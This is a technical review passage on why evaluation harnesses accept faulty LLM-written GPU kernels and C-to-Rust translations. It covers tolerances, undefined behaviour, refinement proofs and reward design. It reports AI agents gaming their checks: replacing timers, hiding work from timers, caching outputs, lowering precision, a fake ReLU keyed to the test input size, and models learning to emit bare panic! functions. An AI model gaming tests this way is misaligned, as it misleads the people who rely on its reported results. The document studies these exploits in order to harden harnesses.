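The usual defence of loose tolerances is that fast kernels have to add numbers in a different order from the reference, so a strict test would reject correct ones. Some harnesses use looser tolerances than KernelBench. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001 for FP32, ten times KernelBench's value.

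The defence holds for some operations. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of random numbers, so each output is the sum of 4,096 products, some positive and some negative. If the products are typically around 1 in size, a typical sum is around 64, and adding the products one at a time in FP32 gives an error of about 0.0001. KernelBench allows an error of 0.0065 on a sum of 64, far more than the kernel needs. But about 20,000 of the 16.8 million sums lie within 0.1 of zero, where KernelBench allows barely more than 0.0001, so a correct kernel would almost certainly fail on some of them.

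The same tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for the matrix product but far too loose for the long softmax, where it is 25 times the largest correct output. Allowing for reordering therefore justifies a larger tolerance for the matrix product, but not for every operation.

Raising the tolerance everywhere can also let through kernels that round their FP32 results to FP16. This rounding changes a result by at most 0.05%, as long as the result is within FP16's range. If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.001, any kernel can round its results this way and pass. With both at 0.0001, such a kernel is sure to pass only if its outputs are smaller than 0.5 in magnitude.

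The better solution is to derive or fit a separate tolerance for each operation, as described earlier. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) fitted tolerances that caught more faulty kernels but rejected 20 correct results. Those rejections were concentrated in operations such as softmax and layer normalization, where errors are usually tiny. The fitted tolerances were therefore tiny too, and a few correct runs with larger errors exceeded them.

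*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a harness that uses an FP64 reference, varies input sizes, and sets a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. In a small test set, the harness caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. This is encouraging, but a harness that wrongly rejected 18% of correct kernels would still pass all 15 about 5% of the time.

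Setting a tolerance is harder when a kernel combines many operations, because each stage passes its errors on to the next. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) splits a large PyTorch program into smaller ones and checks a kernel for each, so a failure shows which part is wrong. It uses a tolerance of 0.0001 throughout, but a harness that checks the parts separately could give each its own tolerance. A kernel that merges several stages to save time may never produce the intermediate results, though, and then the harness can test only the final output.

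### When lower precision counts as cheating

Calculating in a less precise format is one of the easiest ways to make a kernel faster, because the GPU has less data to move and can often use faster hardware. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found that this was the most common exploit on their benchmark, which NVIDIA built from 235 operations in real AI models. Their optimizing agents submitted about 4,060 kernels, and the harness rejected 589 of them (14.5%). The table shows the four most common reasons for rejection.

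| Reason for rejection | Kernels | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work where the timer doesn't see it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving a correct output and returning it again | 67 | 1.6% |

The harness caught these exploits, so they don't show how many wrong kernels it accepted. It combines checks during the run with a language model that reads the code. For BF16 and FP32 tasks, Lin and colleagues also choose a separate absolute tolerance for each set of input sizes. They run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the smallest tolerance that would have been enough, and add 25%. The harness rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference's output is trivial too. That rule alone wouldn't catch the kernel that wrote 0.3% of its softmax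 output, but a calibrated tolerance should.

Lin and colleagues let a kernel use a lower-precision format internally if its inputs and outputs have the right types and it meets the tight tolerances, because some FP32 tasks don't need full FP32 precision. Lower precision can therefore be a legitimate optimization or an exploit, depending on the tolerance.

PyTorch has a setting called TF32, which speeds up FP32 matrix multiplication by rounding its inputs to lower precision. Users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench leaves it off when it times the reference, so a kernel can look fast just by using TF32. Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat using TF32 as normal practice. They turned it on for the reference and added stricter correctness tests. The average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because of the TF32 change.

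The amount of precision a kernel may give up belongs in its specification. KernelBench's tasks don't state it, so the tolerance sets it by default. A task could instead name the number formats a kernel may use internally, and a harness could then check for rounding errors larger than those formats allow.

### Wrong kernels with matching outputs

Some faulty kernels match the reference exactly on every test input, so even a tolerance of 0 would accept them. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs for ReLU are never negative, so returning them unchanged gives the right output. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that did this whenever the input had the size used in the test, which gave a 374x speedup.

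To catch such kernels, Zhang, Yu and colleagues run each one on the original inputs and then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Negative inputs expose the fake ReLU. The extra tests affected results on 11.6% of the problems. A kernel that returns zeros for the long softmax would still pass, because the correct outputs stay below 0.00001 for all four sets of inputs and the tolerance is 0.001. In three other KernelBench tasks, the reference itself returns zeros for any input, so a kernel that returns zeros is correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues dropped these tasks.

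Shah and Shrestha go further with a verifier that runs up to twelve tests, each for a property they expect of a correct kernel. Several of the tests need no tolerance, including one that checks whether the output is identical on five runs. Of the 2,638 accepted kernels in the audit mentioned earlier, 1,043 (39.5%) had at least one fault that doesn't depend on a tolerance, and some had more than one.

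| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| NaNs or infinities don't match the reference's | 868 |
| Output differs between runs | 126 |
| Kernel fails to run | 62 |
| Separate outputs share the same memory | 25 |
| GPU reports an error during the tests | 16 |

Most of the total comes from the first row. Without that test, 229 kernels (8.7%) would remain. Whether the first row counts as a fault depends on which inputs a kernel should handle, because the verifier puts in NaNs and infinities that the kernel's author may never have meant to support. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is meant to replace a particular PyTorch program, so it should do what that program does. They add that a NaN is often the first visible sign that training has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides the problem. That is a good reason not to deploy such a kernel, but calling it faulty is harsh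 if the task mentioned only ordinary numbers.

The second row is also debatable, because some of these outputs may differ only by rounding error from a varying order of addition, which tolerances are meant to allow. Shah and Shrestha also test each kernel on inputs of other sizes, and 18.1% of the kernels this test applied to failed. The 39.5% excludes most of these failures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues deliberately keep the sizes fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster.

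Even so, tightening the tolerance is no substitute for such tests. An older version of KernelBench's check, with a tolerance of 0.01 for every format, accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected. It rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. When Shah and Shrestha lowered the FP32 tolerance to 0.0001, the check still accepted 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejected, only 15% fewer than before.

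Shah and Shrestha inspected 31 disputed kernels from an earlier, slightly larger set. They judged 16 to be clearly broken, eight to be wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and seven to be outside the scope of the tests. As a positive control, they ran seven of their own kernels through the verifier. All seven passed, but they had used six of these to set the tolerances, which weakens the evidence.

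One of the broken kernels multiplied matrices and wrote its result to the same memory on every call, overwriting the previous result, which the program might still need. KernelBench's check accepted the kernel, whose recorded speedup of 4.04 came from reusing the memory.

Baronio and colleagues found a related problem in KernelBench's harness, which let candidates inherit the reference's answers. It worked as follows.

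1. The harness ran the reference, which wrote the right answers into a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness ran the candidate immediately afterwards, and the candidate's output array reused the same block.
3. The candidate calculated part of the output correctly and left the rest of the block as it was.
4. The harness compared the outputs and found the right answer in every position.

With this harness, a kernel that correctly wrote only 0.3% of its softmax output could still have returned a perfect result. The result's rows would add up to 1 and its relative error would be zero, so the kernel would pass all three checks that Agarwal and colleagues propose.

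Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate before the reference. Any answers left over from an earlier trial would then belong to different random inputs and should fail the comparison. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference's outputs separately and run each submission in its own process. A tester can also fill a block of memory the size of the output with NaNs and release it just before the candidate runs. If the candidate reuses that block, any element it skips will be NaN.

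## Undefined behaviour and what a translation must preserve

When a model translates a program from C to Rust, the original program is the obvious reference. In most tasks the reference stands in for a specification, but in translation the goal is to match the reference. Much operating-system and network software is written in C, which lets a faulty program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such faults. Rust prevents most of these faults, except in code that the programmer marks as `unsafe`.

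A differential check can compare the two programs, but on some inputs the C standard doesn't determine what the original does. What the compiled program does on those inputs may depend on the compiler and its settings.

### What the C standard leaves open

*Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda's draft for the committee that maintains the C standard, distinguishes several kinds of behaviour that the standard leaves open. Three of them matter most for translation.

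| Term | What the standard requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined | The compiler's makers choose a behaviour and document it | Whether a `char` can be negative |
| Unspecified | The compiler uses one of several permitted behaviours, with no need to document which | Whether `f` or `g` runs first in `f() + g()` |
| Undefined | Nothing | Signed integer overflow, or writing past the end of an array |

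Implementation-defined behaviour causes little trouble once the developers have named a compiler and a machine, because only one behaviour is then right. Unspecified behaviour allows several right results, and a program that contains it can still be correct, according to *Conformance*, a chapter of the C99 standard. An input that leads to undefined behaviour lies outside the domain, because no result would be wrong.

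The C standard leaves much behaviour undefined on purpose. Suppose an array `a` has five elements and a program runs `a[x] = 0` when x is 42. If the standard required an error message, the program would have to check x before every such write, which takes time. C leaves it to the programmer to keep x between 0 and 4, and compilers rely on this when they optimize the surrounding code.

It can be hard to tell which category applies. Adding 1 to the largest `int` is undefined, but adding 1 to the largest `char` usually isn't, because C first converts the `char` to an `int`, which can normally hold the sum. Converting that sum back to a signed `char` is implementation-defined because the sum is out of range.

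### One comparison with two answers

A C function whose body is `return x + 1 > x;`, where x is a 32-bit `int`, returns 1 (true) for every x up to 2,147,483,646. When x is 2,147,483,647, the largest `int`, the addition overflows and the behaviour is undefined.

On most processors, this addition wraps around to −2,147,483,648 when it overflows, which makes the comparison false. But the compiled program may never perform the addition. *A Guide to Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (Regehr, 2010) explains that the function must return 1 for every x except the largest, for which there is no requirement. A function that always returns 1 satisfies both cases and is faster, so an optimizing compiler can produce that instead.

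When avm (2021) asked about this function on Stack Overflow, another user, dbush, answered with measurements from the GCC 4.8.5 compiler. The table compares them with Rust. *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a page of Rust's documentation, classes overflow as an error but requires a definite result. A debug build, used for testing, must panic (stop with an error). A release build wraps the result around unless the developer turns on overflow checks, as the Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits* explains.

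| Program | Result for x = 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| C, GCC 4.8.5, optimization level -O0 or -O1 | 0 |
| C, GCC 4.8.5, optimization level -O2 or -O3 | 1 |
| C, GCC with the option `-fwrapv`, which makes overflow wrap around | 0 |
| Rust, debug build | Panic |
| Rust, release build | false |
| Rust, release build with overflow checks | Panic |
| Rust, using `x.wrapping_add(1)`, any build | false |

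If a model translates the function word for word, the verdict on this input depends entirely on the build settings. The translation passes if the harness builds the C with -O1 and the Rust in release mode. It fails if the harness builds the C with -O2 instead, and a debug build of the Rust fails against either build of the C.

### Equivalence and refinement

A better definition of a correct translation compares everything the two programs are allowed to do. Write Beh(P) for the set of possible behaviours of a program P, where each behaviour is a record of what the program reads and writes and how it ends. The Rust program R is equivalent to the C program C if

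Beh(R) = Beh(C),

and R refines C if

Beh(R) ⊆ Beh(C).

Refinement allows the translation to settle a choice that the C standard leaves open. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", a C program that calculates `f() + g()` may print "ab" or "ba". Rust always runs `f` first, so the translation prints "ab".

| C code and input | What the C may do | What the Rust does | Equivalent? | Refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
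| `x + 1 > x`, x = 5 | Return 1 | Returns true | Yes | Yes |
| `x + 1 > x`, x = 5 | Return 1 | Panics | No | No |
| `f() + g()` | Print "ab" or "ba" | Prints "ab" | No | Yes |
| `x + 1 > x`, x = 2,147,483,647 | Anything | Returns false | No | Yes |
| `x + 1 > x`, x = 2,147,483,647 | Anything | Panics | No | Yes |

When the C program's behaviour is undefined, Beh(C) contains every possible behaviour. Anything the Rust program does is in that set, so refinement holds. A safe Rust translation could not be equivalent to the C program, because it would also have to allow every possible behaviour.

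A translation is free to behave differently only once the C program reaches the undefined operation. In one of Svoboda's examples, a program prints "Error!" if x is 5 or more and then writes to `a[x]` in a five-element array. According to a note in C23, the latest version of the C standard, output before the undefined operation must still appear. If x is 7, the Rust program must therefore print "Error!" too, and after that it can do anything.

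Where the C program's behaviour is undefined, a translation may do anything, including keep a security hole. A translation that uses `unsafe` code to write past the end of the same array still refines the C program. Refinement therefore doesn't guarantee memory safety, and developers who want it need to check for it separately.

### Discarding inputs on which the C is undefined

The simplest policy for a harness is to ignore differences on inputs where the C has undefined behaviour. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, used this policy to test the published output of eleven translators, all of which had released faulty translations. A difference counted only if the C program met three conditions on that input:

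1. It triggered no report from AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, under either GCC or another compiler, Clang.
2. It gave the same results at -O0, -O1 and -O2.
3. It gave the same results with signed and unsigned `char`.

Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks to a program. AddressSanitizer checks for memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for other undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow. Hassnain excluded an input if one of the runs failed or timed out, or if the input broke a condition stated in the program's name, comments or documentation.

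Using several compiler settings isn't enough to catch undefined behaviour without sanitizers. In *Why/how does gcc compile the undefined behaviour in this signed-overflow test*, iBug asked about a similar comparison, `x + y > y`, that worked on a computer and failed on a phone. Peter Cordes replied that the phone had a newer compiler. GCC 8 replaces the comparison with `x > 0` even at -O0, while GCC 7 doesn't do so even at -O3. With either version, all the optimization levels can give the same result even though the overflow is undefined. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can report the overflow.

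Sanitizers alone aren't enough either. *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing* (Li and Su, 2023) compared the outputs of the same program compiled in different ways and found 36 bugs that sanitizers can't detect. Hassnain compares optimization levels partly because AddressSanitizer doesn't detect reads of uninitialized memory.

Even together, the conditions miss some undefined behaviour, and the harness may then wrongly reject a translation. Hassnain had to exclude two apparent errors by hand. In one, the C program read old data left on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables. In the other, it passed an out-of-range number to `atoi`, a library function that converts text to an integer. Sanitizers can also have bugs. *UBfuzz* (2024) describes a memory error that GCC's AddressSanitizer reports at -O0 but not at -O2.

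The filter may also discard too much. The runs with signed and unsigned `char` remove inputs on which the C program's behaviour is implementation-defined rather than undefined, although Hassnain otherwise treats implementation-defined choices, such as a 64-bit `long`, as part of the program. Removing these inputs is reasonable because the default signedness of `char` differs between common processors.

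A worse example is `uniq`, a standard tool that removes repeated lines. One translation crashes with a memory error, but Hassnain doesn't count the crash because the C program adds 0 to a null pointer on every input, which is undefined in the C17 standard. On ordinary machines this addition does nothing, and `uniq` works. Under a strict rule, then, a translation that crashes where the original doesn't isn't counted as a failure. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) counts "harmless undefined behavior instances" among the false alarms that sanitizers raise.

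Such cases could be common in important software. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues) reports undefined behaviour in the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, though some of it has serious effects, such as missing security checks.

Discarding also removes the inputs that attackers would use, so the harness never checks whether the translation fixed the security hole. This is a risk with tools that start from the output of C2Rust, a program that converts C to Rust almost literally. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) found that when later steps fail to clean up this output, the final Rust inherits the undefined behaviour. The harness can reduce the risk by running the Rust on the discarded inputs and requiring only that it doesn't corrupt memory. Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust, could help check this.

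### Taking the compiled program as the standard

Another policy requires the translation to do whatever the compiled C program does. TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, funds research into translating C to Rust automatically. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) states the programme's rule as "C means what LLVM does". LLVM is the software that both the C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler use to generate machine code. If the C program, compiled with Clang on the test machine, consistently gives the same output for an input, the Rust program must give that output too, even if it results from undefined behaviour.

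The best reason for this rule is that people use the compiled program. GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples*, part of a manual for C developers, says that many C programs traditionally relied on overflow wrapping around. These programs broke the standard but worked in practice until compilers began to optimize more aggressively. The owner of such a program would want the translation to wrap around too, and wouldn't accept a panic. With this rule, the harness also doesn't need to detect undefined behaviour, which no available tool does completely.

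However, upgrading the compiler can then change which translations are correct. For `x + 1 > x`, the right answer when `x` is the largest `int` would depend on the compiler's version and settings. Memory errors are worse, because a read past the end of an array returns whatever the compiler placed there. Safe Rust can't reproduce that except by coincidence or by hard-coding the value, and most people who move to Rust would want the program to stop instead.

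The rule can also turn compiler bugs into requirements. Regehr tested a function that adds 1 to a `char` and checks whether the result is larger than the original. When compiled with one version of Clang, the function returned 0 for the smallest `char`, although the correct answer is 1. Under TRACTOR's rule, a translation compared with that program would also have to return 0.

In practice, TRACTOR doesn't apply the rule to known undefined behaviour. Its automated scoring skips every test that its developers have flagged as involving undefined behaviour, and the developers assess those tests separately and informally. The rule therefore affects the automated score only when a test involves undefined behaviour that nobody noticed.

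### Proving refinement

The most thorough policy is to prove refinement for every valid input. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) does this with a tool called R2C2. Existing mathematical definitions of C and Rust describe programs in different terms, so R2C2 compares the two programs after compiling them to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that both compilers produce.

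One example that R2C2 handles is a function that checks whether a list contains duplicates. The C and Rust versions both copy the list, sort the copy and look for equal neighbours. C keeps the copy in a plain array, while Rust uses a `Vec`, which also stores its length and capacity.

1. An AI agent matches the arguments of the two functions and chooses a common description of the data. Here both arguments represent a list of integers.
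2. R2C2 compiles both functions to LLVM IR and generates an outline of the proof, leaving one part that is specific to this pair of programs.
3. A second agent proves that part. It shows that both copies hold the same list before and after sorting, and that each pass through the two loops compares the same pair of neighbours. Either both loops stop with the same answer or both continue.
4. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the result, so nobody has to trust the agents.
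5. If the second agent decides that no proof exists, it proposes an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input and rejects the counterexample if the C version's LLVM IR has undefined behaviour.

If the list is too long for the C program's stack, the program's behaviour is undefined. The proof doesn't need to cover such lists, because the Rust version may do anything on them.

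Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs, averaging 13.3 lines, which a model had translated into Rust. R2C2 proved 486 (94%) of the translations correct, found counterexamples for 26, and failed on 7 that used features it doesn't support.

Kim and colleagues inspected the 26 counterexamples and found only three real errors. The other 23 were false alarms that came from undefined behaviour in the C. Signed overflow caused 20 of them, and reading or writing past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array caused three. One program allocated an array using `sum + 1`, where `sum` could be the largest `int`. In the C version's LLVM IR, the addition wrapped around, and a later step turned the result into a size of 2³¹. The Rust version turned the result into a far larger size and panicked.

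These false alarms happen because the LLVM IR only has to refine the C source. Where the source has undefined behaviour, the compiler may choose one definite behaviour, and R2C2 then requires the Rust to match it. For example, if Clang had already replaced `x + 1 > x` with 1, R2C2 would reject a Rust version that returned false at the largest `int`. A proof is still reliable if the compilers are correct, because the Rust refines the C version's LLVM IR, which refines the C source. A counterexample needs another check, and running the original C on it with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would presumably remove the 20 overflow cases.

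One of the real errors involved a function that stores the length of a string in an `int`. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the C program copies three characters. The Rust version stores the same length but goes through the whole string, so it panics when it reaches the end of its small array. This difference counts as an error because converting the length to an `int` is implementation-defined, not undefined. Testing is unlikely to reveal it, because the string takes up more than four gigabytes.

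The other two errors concern what happens when the computer runs out of memory. C's `calloc` returns a null pointer, which the calling code can check for, while the usual way of creating a `Vec` panics. Kim and colleagues say that some developers may want to accept this difference, since allocation rarely fails. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares a tool whose translation panics with one whose translation returns a null pointer as C does, which is less typical of Rust but lets the program recover.

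Kim and colleagues also ran VERT, an earlier system that checks translations by testing and by exploring a limited number of steps. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 had proved, and none was genuine. 32 of them arose because VERT requires equal outputs instead of refinement. It therefore rejects, for example, a Rust program that panics where the C program's behaviour is undefined.

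Proofs are still slow for large programs. On average, validating a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91. For QOI, an image-compression library with 312 lines of C, R2C2 took 12.6 hours to validate the function that reads an image and 7 hours for the one that writes it. By comparison, TRACTOR's largest test project has around 100,000 lines. The proofs also depend on models of the library functions and on a person's choice of valid inputs, so a mistake in either could lead R2C2 to accept a wrong translation.

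### When the C program has an ordinary bug

Many bugs involve no undefined behaviour. Suppose the word-counting program is in C and has the bug of counting an empty string after the final full stop. On Bentley's text it gives the share of "the" as 3/30 instead of 3/29. All three policies require the Rust version to return 3/30. The C program's behaviour on this text is defined, so the harness keeps the input. The compiled program returns 3/30, and refinement allows no other result.

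Hassnain applies the same principle. In 12 of the 160 errors in the re-test, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C program. These still counted as errors because the C program was the reference. In one case the Rust code was right and the C program was wrong.

Copying the bug is often the safer choice. Another program may subtract one from the word count to compensate, and it would give wrong results if the translation fixed the bug. Developers who replace a large system piece by piece need each new part to work with the old ones. A harness also can't distinguish a fix from a mistake, because both make the output differ from the reference.

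On the other hand, few people want a translation to keep the original program's bugs. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) says that a translator should preserve the "intended behaviour" of the C code. The translator could then fix the word count, but it would first have to know what the programmer intended. Comments and tests may show this, though they can be wrong or out of date.

TRACTOR's tests include a few programs from the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking code with a hidden harmful effect. A translator that followed the code's apparent intention would remove that effect and fail any test that triggers it. Outside a benchmark, the program's owner would probably be glad to lose the effect, but would want to know that it had been there. One of these programs, which handles luggage, is the one that reads old data from the stack, so the C standard doesn't define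 what it does.

Stopping with an error changes what the program does, even though it may seem like a safe compromise. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* points out that a panic can cause new undefined behaviour if it passes from Rust into untranslated C code. Newer versions of Rust normally stop the whole program instead, which is safer but could still shut down a server that used to survive the bug.

Okhravi and colleagues say it is unclear how best to handle undefined behaviour. They consider silently changing the program's behaviour the worst option. They think preserving the undefined behaviour is better, with adding error handling as an alternative. The same concern applies to ordinary bugs. The people responsible for the software should decide whether to fix a bug, because they can find out who depends on it.

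A sensible procedure is for the translator to copy well-defined behaviour exactly and report anything that looks like a bug. If the developers want it fixed, they can change the C program first, run its existing tests and use the corrected version as the reference. The expected output would then be 3/29, and the harness would reject a translation that still returned 3/30.

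## What checks of C-to-Rust translations have accepted

Translation seems well suited to a differential reward because the C program is a complete, runnable reference. It is right by definition wherever the C standard defines its behaviour. Developers can run it on any number of inputs and record what it does, which fits the advice of Masud and colleagues to use execution as the main reward.

The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the source program a "particularly useful oracle", but adds that a pass covers only the behaviour the chosen inputs trigger. Checks have accepted wrong translations because of this limit, and also because the harness compared too little of that behaviour or none of it.

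### Rewards based on the original program

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to translate single C functions. A larger model writes five test inputs for each function, and the harness runs the C on them and stores the outputs. The execution reward is

−1 if the Rust doesn't compile or passes no test, and otherwise the share of tests it passes.

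With five tests, the possible rewards are −1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Passing one test instead of none raises the reward by 1.2, and each further pass adds 0.2. A function that always returns 0 therefore avoids the −1 penalty if any of the five correct answers is 0.

The full reward is

r = 0.5 × r_exec + 0.5 × r_reason,

where r_exec is the execution reward and r_reason is another model's score for the reasoning that the translator writes before its code. To train the scoring model, Luo and colleagues generated many lines of reasoning for each function. A translation counted +1 if it passed all the tests and −1 if it failed any, and they averaged these values over the steps that led to it. The score for reasoning thus comes from the same kind of test as the execution reward, with the same few inputs per function, and is no independent check on it.

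On 515 test programs, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct translations by a 7-billion-parameter model from 68.35% to 71.07%. With the execution reward alone the share was 70.29%, and with the reasoning score alone it was 70.10%. The three trained versions differ by at most five programs, so the experiment is weak evidence about which part of the reward matters more. GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.31% on the same programs without this training.

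Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, reward compiling as well as running. If the compiler reports N errors, the reward is

R = 1/(1 + N) + A.

For the 2,370 training functions with tests, A is the share of tests passed. Another 310 functions belong to larger projects, and the researchers couldn't run them. For these, A is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles an existing Rust version in wording and structure. The harness tests only whether these translations compile, so one with the wrong behaviour can score well on both compilation and CodeBLEU.

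Feng and colleagues also trained with each part of the reward on its own and tried the resulting models on 145 functions.

| Reward | Translations that compile | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler errors only | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Tests or similarity only | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| Both, with equal weight | 60.7% | 43.5% |

When the reward depended only on compilation, the model learned to write trivial functions, such as ones containing only `panic!`. Rust accepts that body whatever type the function should return, because a panic never returns. Adding tests to the reward fixed this. But on a function with tests, the combined formula still gives a bare `panic!` a reward of 1, while a serious attempt with a single compiler error gets 0.5 because the harness can't run it. Luo and colleagues' formula gives both −1.

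A third formula comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodePivot*, who train a model to translate Python into nine languages, including Rust. As in Luo and colleagues' system, a model writes the test inputs and the source program supplies the outputs. If a translation passes a share x of the tests, it earns

σ(x) = (1 − λ⁻ˣ) / (1 − λ⁻¹),

plus a fixed amount for keeping to the required format. The constant λ is greater than 1, and a larger λ gives more credit for partial success. If λ is 10, passing half the tests earns 0.76 and passing 90% earns 0.97. Li and colleagues argue that getting the main logic roughly right is the hard step, and that corner cases are easy to fix afterwards. But a translation that is nearly right usually fails on the corner cases, and this formula pays the least for them. With λ = 10, passing the last tenth of the tests adds only 0.03.

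Some developers don't run the translations during reinforcement learning. Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train on 600 pairs of languages in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*. Running code in 25 languages at every step would be slow and prone to errors, so they run a large set of translations beforehand, train a model to predict from the code which ones pass, and use its score as the reward. A translation can then earn a high reward even though a test would have caught its mistake.

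The C program isn't always easy to run, either. Luo and colleagues also translated functions from the Linux kernel and from Huawei's products. They had no test cases for these, so they report how many translations compiled and how many used `unsafe`, but not how many were correct.

### What TRACTOR's test vectors compare

The test harness for DARPA's TRACTOR programme checks much more than a function's return value. Each test is a file, called a test vector, that lists a program's inputs and expected outputs. Okhravi and colleagues use slightly different fields for executables and libraries.

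| | Executable | Library |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Command-line arguments, standard input, environment variables | Starting state (such as function arguments), standard input, environment variables |
| **Outputs compared** | Standard output, standard error, return code | Standard output, standard error, final state (such as return values) |

An extended test vector also covers files. A script sets up the directories and files the program needs. A monitoring tool then records which files the program creates, changes or deletes, and the harness compares these files with the stored ones. This matters for a program such as a compressor, which might print nothing and return 0 while writing a corrupt file.

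The outputs have to match exactly unless the test vector includes a pattern for the printed text, which is useful for floating-point numbers. A pattern that is too general would accept wrong outputs. The harness also runs every test vector on the C program whenever someone proposes a change to the collection. This positive control catches stored outputs that the C program doesn't produce.

Translators receive the C code without the test vectors, and the developers don't see some of the programs at all before the evaluation. Okhravi and colleagues call a translation correct if it matches the original on every test vector. They say that this check is only as good as the tests' coverage, and they still don't claim that a passing translation is equivalent to the original.

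### Eleven translators tested again

In November 2026, Hassnain published the re-test with the undefined-behaviour filter mentioned earlier. From 69 candidate systems, Hassnain kept the 34 that use a language model to write or repair Rust, were public by the end of October, and report a success rate from an automatic check. In 25 of them, a repair loop runs the translation on some inputs and has the model revise the translation if it fails. Only six of these 25 report results on inputs the loop hadn't used.

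Eleven of the 34 systems had released both the original C and their Rust translations in a form that Hassnain could run. Fixed scripts, rather than a language model, generated nearly all the inputs. Integer arguments took the smallest and largest values in their range, powers of two and the numbers next to them, and some values in between. Command-line tools ran with single options and pairs of options, on files including empty, binary and very large ones. The harness compared every output it could capture, and a difference counted only if the C passed the filter.

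One mistake in a translation can cause thousands of differences, so Hassnain counted the causes, called defects, rather than the differences. A language model grouped the differences by cause. Hassnain labelled a sample of 12 cases without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on the cause of all nine defects in the sample, but disagreed on whether two of the cases should count, so the totals could be off by a few.

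The re-test found 160 defects in 126 of the nearly 1,000 translations. Hassnain classes 93 of them as outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs that the C handles in a defined way. The remaining 13 are the 12 mentioned earlier, in which the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded output, and one that involves shifting a negative number. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 faulty translations, and 56 of those 86 contained an outright error.

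| System | Translations tested | Faulty | Faulty and accepted by the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| RustAssure, Syzygy and PtrTrans | 6 | 3 | No verdict on record |

These figures are better evidence about the checks than about how well models translate today. Some of the systems date from 2024, and the samples range from a single library to hundreds of short functions. Kim and colleagues found only three real errors, but they used a much newer model, gpt-6-sol, and very short programs. A better translator makes fewer mistakes for a check to miss, but it doesn't improve the check.

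For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the error. Better inputs might have been enough to catch the error in only 33 of these, because the other 48 are from VERT, whose released check hardly compared anything.

### An assertion that no run could reach

VERT first mechanically converts the C program to Rust. The result is ugly but should behave like the C, so VERT uses it as the reference for the model's translation. It compares the two with a fuzzer, which runs them on many inputs. For some programs it also uses Kani, a model checker that tries to prove an assertion for all inputs within set limits. The assertion, at the end of the harness, is that the two results are equal.

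Kani verifies that the assertion never fails in any run that reaches it. If no run reaches it, the check passes vacuously, whatever the two programs do. In VERT's released harness, the translation first runs on the fixed value 12, and Kani then chooses 0 or 1 as the input for the reference. VERT recorded 90 passes for this check, and no run reached the assertion in any of them. Those passes included 21 of the faulty translations.

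One of these should calculate hexagonal numbers, n(2n − 1). The translation adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The two formulas agree only when

n(2n − 1) = n², or n² − n = 0,

so n must be 0 or 1. Those are exactly the two inputs that Kani could choose. Even if the harness had run both programs on the same input and reached the assertion, it would have accepted this translation. It had a harness fault and an input fault at once, and fixing either one alone wouldn't have helped.

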